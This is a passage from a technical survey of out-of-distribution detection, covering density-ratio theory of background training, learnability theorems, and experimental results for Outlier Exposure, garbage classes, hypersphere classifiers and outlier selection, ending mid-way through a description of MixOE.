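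Suppose a round shape could be a 0 or a letter O, but no other digit. If the shape is equally common among the digits and the background letters and $\lambda = 1$, then $w$ is 0.5 and the ideal score for "0" is $0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55$. If the shape is three times as common among the letters as among the digits, $w$ falls to 0.25 and the score to 0.325.

Dividing the top and bottom of $w(x)$ by $p_{\text{bg}}(x)$ shows that it depends on the two densities only through their ratio:

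$$w(x) = \frac{R(x)}{R(x) + \lambda}, \qquad R(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{bg}}(x)}$$

Background examples therefore teach the network how much more common an input is in the known data than in the background data. The formula doesn't measure whether the input is unusual in absolute terms.

The other losses lead to the same ratio. With a garbage class, the ideal garbage score is $1 - w(x)$. With energy margins, the ideal energy is a weighted average of the two margins, $w(x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1 - w(x))\,m_{\text{out}}$. For the CIFAR-10 margins of −23 and −5, an input equally likely to come from either source should have an energy of −14. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that, with unlimited data, both methods are equivalent to a plain two-way classifier that separates known data from background.

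Under the equal-scores loss, the highest softmax score also depends on how clearly the input belongs to a single class. A smudged digit that could equally be a 4 or a 9 has an ideal score of 0.5 even if no letter looks like it. The round shape above has almost the same score when $w$ is 0.44. This added factor makes the score slightly worse at separating known data from the training background. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that it also makes the score less dependent on which background the developer chose.

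Their experiments with CIFAR-10 as the known data illustrate the trade-off. They trained a network with a garbage class, using OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the background data, and set the threshold so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed. When they used the garbage score as the test, the network accepted only 0.05% of new OpenImages pictures (known unknowns) but 72% of pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs from 100 other classes (unknown unknowns). When they used the same network's highest known-class score instead, it accepted 1.65% and 55%. A classifier trained without any background accepted 60% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, so the garbage score did worse on these unknown unknowns than no background training.

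Across five combinations of known and background data, Outlier Exposure, the garbage class and the two-way classifier accepted between 18% and 20% of unwanted test images on average, compared with 61% for ordinary classifiers. We would expect such similar results if the three methods estimate the same quantities, although the theory covers only the ideal outputs they converge to. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that this convergence "can be infinitely slow" and that each method may have its own biases.

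### Inputs that neither data source covers

The derivation divides by $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{bg}}(x)$, which is only possible where at least one density is positive. Where only the known data has positive density, $w$ is one and the ideal network classifies as usual. Where only the background has positive density, $w$ is zero and the scores are equal. Where both densities are zero, the network's output does not affect the loss.

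In practice, many unknown unknowns fall into this last group, such as a Devanagari character that resembles none of the digits and Latin letters used in training. Collecting ten times as many digits and letters wouldn't change that. For such inputs, the transfer assumption is a claim about what the network does where training doesn't specify an output. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend a background distribution that covers the whole input space, so that $w(x)$ is defined everywhere.

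A gap in coverage is not the only problem. The ideal output can be confidently wrong even where both densities are positive. Suppose each input is a single number. The known data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the background a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same spread, and $\lambda = 1$. The logarithm of the density ratio is

$$\log R(x) = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-4)^2}{2} = 8 - 4x$$

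The ideal network accepts inputs below 2 and rejects those above it. At $x = 3$ the logarithm is −4, so the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of the background, and the network rejects the input. At $x = -6$ the logarithm is 32, so the odds in favour of "known" are $e^{32}$ to 1, or about 79 trillion to 1. The network therefore accepts the input, although only about one known input in a billion lies that far to the left. The odds in favour of "known" are much lower at 0, the most typical known input, where they are $e^8$ to 1, or about 2,981 to 1.

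The calculation is correct. Inputs near −6 are extremely rare in the known data but far rarer in the background, so an input there that came from one of these two sources would almost certainly be from the known data. The result is useless in practice because a real input at −6 probably comes from a third source absent from training.

Now replace the background with a uniform distribution on the interval from −10 to 10, which has a density of 0.05 throughout. The network should accept an input where the known density exceeds 0.05:

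$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2} > 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |x| < \sqrt{-2\log\!\big(0.05\sqrt{2\pi}\big)} \approx 2.04$$

Only a band around zero remains, which contains about 96% of the known data. The table compares the two backgrounds.

| Input | Known density | Odds of "known", background centred on 4 | Odds of "known", uniform background |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.000000006 | 79 trillion to 1 | 1 to 8.2 million |
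| 0 | 0.399 | 2,981 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 1 to 55 | 1 to 11 |
| 12 | practically zero | 1 to $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | unlimited |

The last row shows that the uniform background only helps the classifier reject inputs within the interval it covers. At $x = 12$ its density is zero while the known density is tiny but positive, so the ideal answer is "known" with complete certainty. The background centred on 4 would have led to the correct answer, "unknown". Widening the interval to ±100 would fix the problem at 12, but it would also lower the background density to 0.005 and extend the accepted band from ±2.04 to ±2.96. Restoring the original band would require ten times the background weight.

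With a finite training set, a very low density has much the same effect as a density of zero. A million examples from each of the two normal distributions would almost certainly include none near −6. Logistic regression, a classifier whose log-odds form a straight line, would learn roughly $8 - 4x$ and extend that line to −6. A more flexible network could reject −6 with hardly any change in the loss.

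### Density level sets and the cost of covering everything

The uniform case has a longer history in anomaly detection. There, a developer has examples of normal behaviour, such as the vibrations of a healthy jet engine, and wants an alarm for everything else. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the common idea that anomalies are not concentrated. They compare the data with a reference distribution $\mu$ and write $h(x)$ for the density of the data relative to $\mu$. An input is normal if $h(x)$ exceeds a chosen threshold $\rho$. The normal inputs form a density level set, and the band of ±2.04 above is an example with $\rho = 1$.

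Steinwart and colleagues show that finding a level set is the same problem as classification. Label the real data 1 and samples from $\mu$ as −1, and give the real data a share $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ of the total weight. The probability of label 1 at $x$ is then

$$\frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}$$

which is more than one half exactly when $h(x) > \rho$. This is the weight $w(x)$ from before, with the background as the reference distribution and $\lambda$ as the threshold. It follows that training against a background finds a level set of the known data, measured relative to that background. As Steinwart and colleagues put it, "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ". Choosing letters, photographs or random noise as background is a choice of what will count as anomalous.

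Their measure of success weights a disagreement between the estimated and the true level set by the probability that $\mu$ gives to the region where they disagree. Errors in a region with no reference data therefore don't affect it, just as they don't affect the loss. In an extension of the theory, Steinwart and colleagues define the density ratio as zero where both densities vanish, which would put such inputs among the anomalies, but this is a mathematical convention that ordinary training doesn't enforce.

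A uniform reference over all possible inputs would remove the blind spot, and many older anomaly detectors implicitly assume one. For images, however, it would require an impossibly large number of samples. Dividing the interval from −10 to 10 into pieces of length one gives 20 pieces, which a few hundred samples will easily fill. In ten dimensions, the same division gives about ten trillion cells. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be dark or bright, there would be $2^{784}$ different images, or about $10^{236}$. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) therefore describe classification against uniform noise as ineffective and inefficient in high dimensions in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*.

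The samples are also uninformative, because almost every image drawn uniformly at random looks like television static. In theory, a classifier trained with unlimited static would reject a handwritten Q, because the density of digits at that image is practically zero. With only a million static images, however, it just has to tell smooth strokes from speckle, and a Q also consists of smooth strokes. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the equivalence between estimating the density of images and telling them from noise to explain why direct density estimation is a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. They consider it unreasonable to expect a network to learn much about other classes by separating certain natural images from noise.

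Outlier Exposure instead uses a varied collection of natural images as the reference. This concentrates the samples on plausible inputs but provides no guarantee for the rest of the input space.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

The density-ratio result describes only one family of losses, so a better algorithm might still reject unknown unknowns by using the known data more cleverly. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examine what any algorithm could achieve without examples of unwanted inputs. They deliberately leave out background data because they consider access to OOD examples during training a strong assumption.

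Their framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of when a finite sample is enough to learn from. A domain is a pair of distributions, one for known-class inputs with their labels and one for unwanted inputs. The algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ known-class examples and selects a function from a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$, for instance all the functions that a network of a certain size can compute. Its risk $R_D$ is the average cost of its errors on a test mixture of both kinds of input. OOD detection is learnable in a collection of domains if some algorithm satisfies

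$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every domain $D$ in the collection. The algorithm need not be perfect, since the definition compares it with the best function in $\mathcal{H}$. But a single sequence $\epsilon(n)$ has to work for all domains, whatever the unwanted inputs are and however often they occur.

If the collection contains every possible domain, learning fails for any hypothesis space whose functions differ in what they reject, because known and unwanted inputs may overlap. For example, suppose every input is a vertical stroke that could be a digit 1 or a lower-case l. If 10% of test inputs are letters, the best policy is to accept every input and be wrong 10% of the time. If 90% are letters, the best policy is to reject every input, again with 10% errors. The training data contains only digits in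 both cases, so the algorithm has to follow the same policy in both, however many digits it is trained on. A policy of always accepting or always rejecting will therefore be wrong 90% of the time in one of them.

The AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of unwanted inputs, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. For example, known inputs might take two forms, A and B, equally often, while all unwanted inputs look like A in one domain and like B in another. Ranking B above A gives an AUROC of 0.75 in the first domain and 0.25 in the second, and ranking A above B reverses the figures. The known data is identical in both domains, so it gives no basis for choosing the right ranking.

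No system can tell an l from a 1 if they are the same image, so Fang and colleagues also consider domains in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. Their result uses the VC dimension of the hypothesis space, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary classification but not in OOD detection. Learning is impossible over the collection of all non-overlapping domains if the VC dimension is finite, every input is rejected by at least one function, and there is no limit on how many inputs a function can accept. Standard fully connected networks, in which every unit is linked to every unit of the next layer, meet these conditions when the set of possible inputs is infinite.

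### Conditions that restore learnability

Fang and colleagues also identify conditions that make learning possible. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite. For non-overlapping domains and sufficiently large fully connected networks, this condition is both necessary and sufficient, including when rejection uses a threshold on the softmax score or the energy. A finite number helps because an algorithm can then succeed by accepting only the exact inputs in its training set. It never accepts an unwanted input, and with enough data it will have stored nearly every known one.

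Digital images technically meet this condition, since there are finitely many greyscale images of MNIST size ($256^{784}$, or about $10^{1888}$). In the worst case, an algorithm that memorises inputs could need a training set on that scale, so the theorem provides little assurance for a training set of 60,000 digits.

Learning is also possible if the known data can come from only finitely many distributions and a compatibility condition holds. For each of those distributions, $\mathcal{H}$ must contain a single function that is nearly optimal on both the known data and every kind of unwanted input that could accompany it. Fang and colleagues regard the finite limit as realistic because developers work with a limited number of datasets. Most of the difficulty lies in the compatibility condition, however. A digit network meets it only if one function handles every kind of unwanted input under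 consideration, and someone has to decide which kinds to consider.

OOD detection can also be learnable when the densities are bounded. Suppose that an equal mixture of known and unwanted inputs has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere in some fixed region, and that no inputs fall outside it. Because of the lower bound, any part of the region without known inputs must contain unwanted ones. OOD detection is then learnable if $\mathcal{H}$ is not too complex and contains an error-free function for every domain. The bound provides the same kind of information as a uniform background in the one-dimensional example, but it is an assumption and requires no samples.

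Fang and colleagues also apply their theory to the usual distinction between far and near unknowns. They define far unknowns as inputs more than a fixed distance $\tau$ from every known input, and show that detecting them is learnable if the hypothesis space is suitable and the set of inputs is bounded. Under these conditions, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds in the limit of unlimited training data. Near unknowns may overlap with the known classes, and the impossibility results can then apply. Fang and colleagues leave open whether near unknowns can feasibly be detected, and advise against expecting one algorithm to work in every situation.

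### Uniform and non-uniform learning

Requiring one sample size to work for all domains is a strict condition. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker version, non-uniform learnability. In the weaker version, the algorithm must still reach any desired accuracy with high probability, but it may keep drawing known-class examples until its stopping rule is met. The number of examples it needs can differ from one domain to another, with no upper limit across all domains.

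Far unknowns show the difference between uniform and non-uniform learning. If every unwanted input is more than $\tau$ away from every known one, an algorithm can safely accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example. Its only errors are rejections of known inputs that are farther than $\tau$ from every training example. Now suppose the known data forms $k$ equally common clusters that are far apart. A sample of $N$ examples reaches at most $N$ clusters, so if $k$ is $10N$, the algorithm rejects at least 90% of known inputs. Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed $N$ is enough for all domains. A non-uniform learner can keep collecting training examples and testing itself on fresh known-class examples until it rejects very few of them.

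A uniform guarantee is possible again if the known data fits inside a region of known diameter $R$, because a limited number of balls can then cover the region. That number grows roughly as $(R/\tau)^n$ in $n$ dimensions. If $R$ is ten times $\tau$, ten balls cover a line segment, but a hundred-dimensional region may need about $10^{100}$.

The balls are an instance of a general procedure that Garov and Chaudhuri propose. Given a sample, consider every domain that could have produced it, and accept only those inputs that are outside the unwanted region in all of them. By construction this never accepts an unwanted input. The procedure works if it eventually accepts most known inputs as well, which depends on the domains one is willing to rule out beforehand:

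| Assumption about the domains | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unwanted regions do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| The regions are more than a known distance apart | Possible | Possible if the known region has a bounded diameter |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes gradually | Possible | Possible if the known region has a bounded diameter |
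| No overlap, and the known region is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, convex known region, and the known data has a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even with a bounded diameter |

The third row matters most for near unknowns because it requires no fixed gap. "Gradually" here means Hölder continuity, which limits how much a density $f$ can differ between nearby points: $|f(x) - f(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$. If the density of unwanted inputs is zero at a known example, it can't be large nearby. For example, on a line with $C = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the interval within 0.01 of such an example contains at most 0.02% of all unwanted inputs. Small balls around the training examples therefore contain few unwanted inputs, even though some may be arbitrarily close to the examples.

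A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so an algorithm learning one can accept everything enclosed by its training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri describe how this fails when nearly all known data lies exactly on the edge of a circle. The polygon spanned by any finite sample touches that edge only at its corners, so it misses almost all known inputs. Requiring the data to have a density excludes this case, because the edge has no area.

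The first row strengthens the negative result of Fang and colleagues. Their proof relied on the limited capacity of the hypothesis space, but Garov and Chaudhuri find that learning is impossible even when any function is allowed and the sample size is unlimited. If unwanted inputs make up a share $\alpha$ of the test data, no algorithm can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every non-overlapping domain. When half the test data is unwanted, this bound is 25%.

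They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever $\mathcal{H}$ contains an error-free function for each domain. In their counterexample, each function accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and the hypothesis space has a VC dimension of only 1. A finite sample rules out only the numbers it contains, so the exception could still be any of infinitely many others. An algorithm that guards against all of them has to reject nearly every number it has not seen.

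### From the theorems to trained networks

Garov and Chaudhuri, like Fang and colleagues, exclude background examples from their analysis. Adding such examples doesn't by itself remove the obstacle. Suppose the background is a fixed set of letters and unknown unknowns may come from anywhere else. The algorithm can learn from the letters how to treat letters, but it faces the original problem in the rest of the input space. Background examples help there only if a further condition connects them with the unknown unknowns. For instance, if every unknown unknown lay within a certain distance of some background example, and no known input lay that close, rejecting everything within that distance would be enough. The transfer assumption is such a condition, but it specifies no distance or other property that a developer could check.

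The positive results also depend on a measure of distance, but they don't specify the space in which to measure it. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, so a gap between known and unwanted images is more plausible in the feature vectors of a trained network than in the raw images. Garov and Chaudhuri mention this possibility. Whether a particular network's features contain such a gap depends on its training, and neither paper's theorems cover that.

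The negative results are just as hard to apply to a particular network because they are worst-case statements. For every algorithm, some domain in the collection defeats it, but no adversary picks the domain a developer works with. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data has favourable properties, and they suspect that analysing average rather than worst-case risk would give more encouraging results. They acknowledge that their own results generally fall short of explaining how well detectors do in practice.

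Experiments by Liznerski and colleagues show that a classifier can learn to reject anomalies from far fewer background examples than the theory suggests. They treated one class of natural images as normal and all other classes of the same dataset as anomalies, then trained an ordinary two-way classifier to separate the normal class from random natural images. On classes from ImageNet, 256 random outliers were enough to beat the best previous methods, and a single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 0.793. The density ratio does not explain these results, because a few hundred images leave practically the whole input space uncovered. The network must have learned to reject inputs far from its example outliers, in a way that happened to suit the test.

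The same experiments include cases where this didn't happen. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the classifier needed many outliers to do well. It also needed more when the normal data combined many classes. For photographs of manufactured parts, where an anomaly may be a slightly damaged screw, random natural images were of little use as outliers.

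## Which unseen inputs the benefit carries over to

Dhamija and colleagues found that a two-feature digit network that had learned to reject handwritten letters also rejected small photographs of animals and vehicles, but one that had learned to reject the photographs still accepted letters. They attributed the difference to similarity. Letters resemble digits, so the network can reject them only by learning what is particular to digits. To reject photographs, it may only need to learn that digits are plain strokes on an empty background, which is also true of letters.

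The earlier one-dimensional example with two normal distributions behaves the same way. The ideal classifier places its boundary halfway between the mean of the known data, 0, and the mean of the background. Let a background centred on 4 stand for letters and one centred on 20 for photographs:

| New input | Background centred on 4 | Background centred on 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (a letter) | Rejected | Accepted |
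| 20 (a photograph) | Rejected | Rejected |
| −6 (neither) | Accepted | Accepted |

The near background puts the boundary at 2, which excludes everything to its right. The far background puts the boundary at 10, which leaves the letters inside it. Neither background helps with rejecting inputs at −6, on the other side of the known data. That would require a second background on the left, because moving the existing one closer wouldn't help.

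On a line, two backgrounds, one on each side, are enough to enclose the known data. In $n$ dimensions, enclosing a region takes at least $n+1$ flat boundaries, so a background needs more variety as the number of features grows. Deep networks can learn curved boundaries, so this minimum doesn't strictly apply to them, but nothing in the loss makes a boundary curve around a side with no examples.

### Letters or photographs as background

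For the digit experiments, Dhamija and colleagues trained three networks with letters as background and one without any background. The CCR at an FPR of 0.001 was as follows:

| Unwanted test images | Softmax, no background | Garbage class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| NotMNIST letters | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
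| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The choice of target matters most for Devanagari, where the equal-scores losses achieve twice what the garbage class does with the same letters. Training on letters also helps a network reject photographs, but it could add little because a network trained without background examples already reached 0.86 on them. Dhamija and colleagues mention in their discussion that the benefit does not carry over in the reverse direction, but they give no CCR, so the size of the failure is unknown.

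NotMNIST contains letters, as the background data did, but for the two equal-scores losses it was slightly harder than Devanagari, a script absent from the training data. At an FPR of 0.0001, the Entropic Open-Set network reached 0.71 on Devanagari and 0.42 on NotMNIST. The NotMNIST letters come from printed typefaces, many of them decorative, while the digits, the background letters and the Devanagari characters are all handwritten. Evidently, two images of the same letter can differ more for a network than two handwritten characters from different scripts.

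The second experiment used photographs throughout. A ResNet-18 learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 as background. Dhamija and colleagues tested it on the other half and on street-view house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. Again the FPR is 0.001:

| Unwanted test images | Softmax, no background | Garbage class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere | Objectosphere, score times feature length |
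|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Unseen CIFAR-100 categories | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

On images of house numbers, the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than training without background data at all four false positive rates that Dhamija and colleagues report, and the garbage class barely improved on plain softmax. On the unseen CIFAR-100 categories, every method that used background data at least doubled the correct classification rate, but even the best one rejected about three quarters of the known-class images.

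This fits the idea of sides. The background categories come from the same collection as the unseen ones and probably surround them in many respects, while a house number differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph in ways that the background images do not. The evidence is thin because Dhamija and colleagues give one figure per method, with no spread over repeated training runs, and an FPR of 0.001 on the 4,500 unseen CIFAR-100 images means accepting only four or five of them.

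### Outlier Exposure and its test sets

A large, unsorted collection should contain outliers on many sides of the known data. Hendrycks and colleagues tested such collections in 2018, and their experiments became the usual point of comparison. They trained classifiers for house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers. For two more classifiers, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 categories, after removing the images in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. One classified Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 of the standard classes, and the other classified Places365, a set of scenes such as kitchens and harbours. They tested each classifier on eight or nine kinds of unwanted image, from random noise and blobs to textures, emojis and photographs of other classes.

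The main error measure for Outlier Exposure is the share of known-class images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the unwanted ones. Later papers usually report the reverse, the share of unwanted images accepted when 95% of known ones are accepted, so the two figures can't be compared directly. On average, Outlier Exposure cut this error rate from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10, from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100, from 66.3% to 14.0% for Tiny ImageNet and from 63.5% to 28.2% for Places365. Text classifiers also improved. For a classifier of newsgroup posts trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, the average AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.977.

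These averages mix easy and hard cases. Some of the individual AUROCs show how unevenly the benefit was spread:

| Known classes | Unwanted test images | Without outliers | With Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.647 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.714 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.933 |
| Places365 | Emojis and icons | 0.827 | 0.999 |
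| Places365 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.865 |
| Places365 | 69 other scene categories | 0.615 | 0.631 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 0.728 | 0.979 |

For a Places365 classifier, the gain nearly vanishes on other scenes, the inputs that most resemble the known classes. It also nearly vanishes when a CIFAR-100 classifier is tested on CIFAR-10. The two datasets share no classes, but some of their classes are similar, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. Tiny images from the web include many vehicles, but training on them apparently didn't teach the network to tell pickup trucks from other trucks.

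The large gain for the Tiny ImageNet classifier is an apparent exception. Its known classes, unseen test classes and outliers all came from ImageNet, whose categories form a hierarchy. Removing the 1,000 standard classes from the outliers therefore leaves many closely related ones. A test image of one dog breed is formally an unknown unknown even if other breeds are among the outliers. The scene classifier did not benefit in this way, because most ImageNet categories are objects rather than scenes.

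One result from the same experiments goes against the asymmetry between letters and photographs. When the house-number classifier was trained with natural images as outliers, its false alarms on photographed letters and other characters fell from 6.4% to 0.1%, so learning to reject photographs also helped it reject letters. This may be partly because house numbers are themselves colour photographs and share more with the outliers than handwritten digits do. A web collection of this size may also include signs and printed words, and Hendrycks and colleagues had removed characters such as "O" and "l" from the test because they look like digits. Detection also improved somewhat when they used natural images as outliers for handwritten digits. It is therefore too strong to say that training on a far background never helps with near inputs. The same background can be closer to some known data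 than to others, and a varied background may contain some near examples by accident.

When the benefit seems not to carry over, the score used to detect unseen inputs can be part of the reason. For a Tiny ImageNet classifier tested on Gaussian noise, Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC of the highest softmax score only to 0.765. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead scored inputs by the equal-scores loss, which uses the scores of all 200 classes, the same network reached 0.971.

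### What makes an auxiliary collection useful

Hendrycks and colleagues varied the training outliers to see which properties mattered. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how rare the unwanted images are. With one unwanted image for every five known ones, random guessing would score about 0.17. A CIFAR-10 classifier scored 0.592 when trained without outliers and 0.905 when trained with tiny images from the web. With outliers from only ten CIFAR-100 classes it scored 0.785. The score rose to 0.851 with 30 classes and 0.853 with 50, and adding classes beyond 50 hardly helped.

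Adding classes normally adds images too, so this series alone can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of size. Using all of CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier brought almost no improvement, because those images cover only ten classes. But 50,000 images from the web collection worked nearly as well as the many more used in the main experiments. The varied set was therefore far more useful for the same number of images, although the two comparisons involve different known classes.

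The outliers helped more when they resembled the known data, though they didn't have to resemble the test inputs, as the emoji results show. For text, Hendrycks and colleagues processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the known-class texts, and detection improved significantly. Without this step, a network can tell the two sources apart by a superficial cue, perhaps formatting, and reach a low loss without learning anything about content.

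Training outliers can also resemble the known data in a way that doesn't help. Images from the known classes with added noise are very close to the known data, pixel for pixel. A network trained with these images as outliers learned to recognise the noise, and it detected other unfamiliar images no better than before.

### When a few outliers are enough

With only 256 random outliers, Liznerski and colleagues beat earlier methods at separating one ImageNet class from the others, which is surprising if variety matters this much. The table below uses the full outlier collections and gives AUROCs averaged over the choice of normal class. The middle column shows the best method in their comparison that uses no outliers and also trains its network from scratch.

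| Dataset | Without outliers | Two-way classifier with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 0.590 | 0.841 |
| DTD, 47 kinds of texture | 0.568 | 0.733 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| MNIST | 0.976 | 0.984 |

The bird and texture rows overstate the advantage of using outliers, because Liznerski and colleagues had only one rather weak method to compare against in those rows. Even so, the absolute figures are well below those for ordinary object classes. Bird species differ in small ways, and random photographs contain few examples of such differences.

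An earlier version of *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) gave the number of background images needed for ImageNet as 64 rather than 256, mainly because the best competing result at the time was 0.857 instead of 0.916. The number needed therefore depends on which method the classifier has to beat.

Ruff and colleagues also restricted the outliers to a single class. A network trained only to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting things that aren't automobiles, even though the test contained no beavers. A beaver differs from a car in outline, colour, texture and setting, and most other objects differ from a car in at least some of these ways. Ruff and colleagues suggest that a single natural image is informative because it has structure at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape.

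They tested this by blurring 64 outliers, which removes the fine detail first. Performance dropped quickly with even slight blurring. This fits their explanation, but blurring also lets the network separate the two groups by sharpness alone. The text experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such an easy cue would hurt performance by itself, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the lost detail.

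Liznerski and colleagues compared the ordinary two-way classifier with a second one that closes off the known data on all sides by design. Their hypersphere classifier accepts an input if its feature vector $F(x)$ lies close to the origin. The loss is

$$J_H(x) = \begin{cases} \lVert F(x) \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a known-class example} \\[4pt] -\log\!\big(1 - e^{-\lVert F(x) \rVert^2}\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier} \end{cases}$$

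The loss for an outlier is 0.46 when its feature vector has length 1 and 0.02 when it has length 2, so the loss pushes outliers away from the centre but not in any particular direction. The Objectosphere loss does the opposite and puts the background at the centre. In practice, Liznerski and colleagues used a variant of the first loss that grows more slowly with distance.

The closed region helped when the outliers provided little information. On CIFAR-10, the hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary classifier with fewer than about eight outliers, and on ImageNet and the bird species with fewer than about 32. With more outliers, the ordinary classifier was slightly better. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary classifier needed many outliers, while the hypersphere classifier did well with just one. When a few outliers cover only one side of the known data, a closed region still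 limits what the classifier accepts on the other sides, which partly makes up for the missing outliers.

When training uses a single outlier, performance depends heavily on which image it is. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst outliers with an evolutionary algorithm. On ten ImageNet classes, the ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.755 with the best outlier and 0.263 with the worst, which is far below chance. The earlier figure of 0.793 for a single outlier came from the hypersphere classifier. Because the search used the test data to pick the image, these scores are limits rather than results a developer could expect. The worst outliers often had colours similar to those of the known class. If the only outlier shares its colours with the known class, the network has to rely on some incidental difference to separate them, and it may then mistake most other objects for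 the known class.

On the photographs of manufactured parts, training with even the full set of random images helped little. The ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.66 and the hypersphere classifier about 0.70, while the best published method for that dataset, which trains without such outliers, is near 0.99. Adding more outliers had almost no effect. A scratched screw is much closer to an intact screw than any random photograph is, so the random images all lie far beyond the boundary between intact and defective parts.

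The small numbers of outliers apply to a single normal class, so they are of little help in estimating how many background examples a network with ten or a thousand classes needs.

### Selecting hard outliers

If near outliers are more useful for training, a developer can search a large collection for them. The developer runs the current network over a batch of candidate outliers, ranks them by how confidently the network assigns them to known classes, and trains it to reject the highest-ranked ones. As the network learns to reject these, other candidates rank highest and are selected instead.

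The equal-scores loss already does some of this without selection, because its gradient grows with the top score. With ten classes, the gradient on the top logit is 0.80 for an outlier with a top score of 0.90, and 0.02 for one with a top score of 0.12. Selection strengthens the effect and saves computation by skipping outliers whose scores are already nearly equal.

A strict selection rule that keeps only the background examples the network finds hard to reject can leave one side of the known data uncovered. Suppose the known data lies around 0 and the background examples lie near 4 and −12. The network soon learns to reject the examples near −12 easily, so the rule keeps only those near 4. With no training examples beyond the left boundary, that boundary can drift outwards without raising the loss until the rule happens to sample that side again.

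Hendrycks and colleagues saw a mild version of this trade-off. When they gave more weight to difficult outliers, detection improved for the hardest unwanted images but became slightly worse for images without plausible local structure, such as noise. They conclude that close examples "do not necessarily teach the detector all valuable heuristics". The experiment shows that the trade-off exists but not how large it can become, because it covers only one weighting method and they report no figures for it.

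A second hazard grows with the size of the collection. Some of the outliers that look most like a known class actually belong to it, such as an unlabelled cat in a web collection when "cat" is one of the classes. Random sampling would rarely pick these images, but a search for the hardest outliers picks them first, and training on them teaches the network to reject real cats. Yaeger and colleagues had weakened their negative training because of a similar conflict.

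More recent comparisons don't show a clear advantage for selection. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested both POEM, a method that mines outliers near the boundary, and plain Outlier Exposure. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, a CIFAR-10 network accepted 17.8% of unwanted images with POEM and 13.8% with plain Outlier Exposure. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the figures were 67.8% and 61.9%. These results don't support the idea that harder outliers are generally better, but they don't isolate the effect of selection, because the two methods differ in more than their choice of outliers.

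### Mixing outliers with known examples

Instead of searching for near outliers, a developer can move ordinary ones closer. Mixture Outlier Exposure, or MixOE, blends a known-class image $x_{\text{in}}$ with an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$, pixel by pixel, and blends their targets in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\, x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\, u$$

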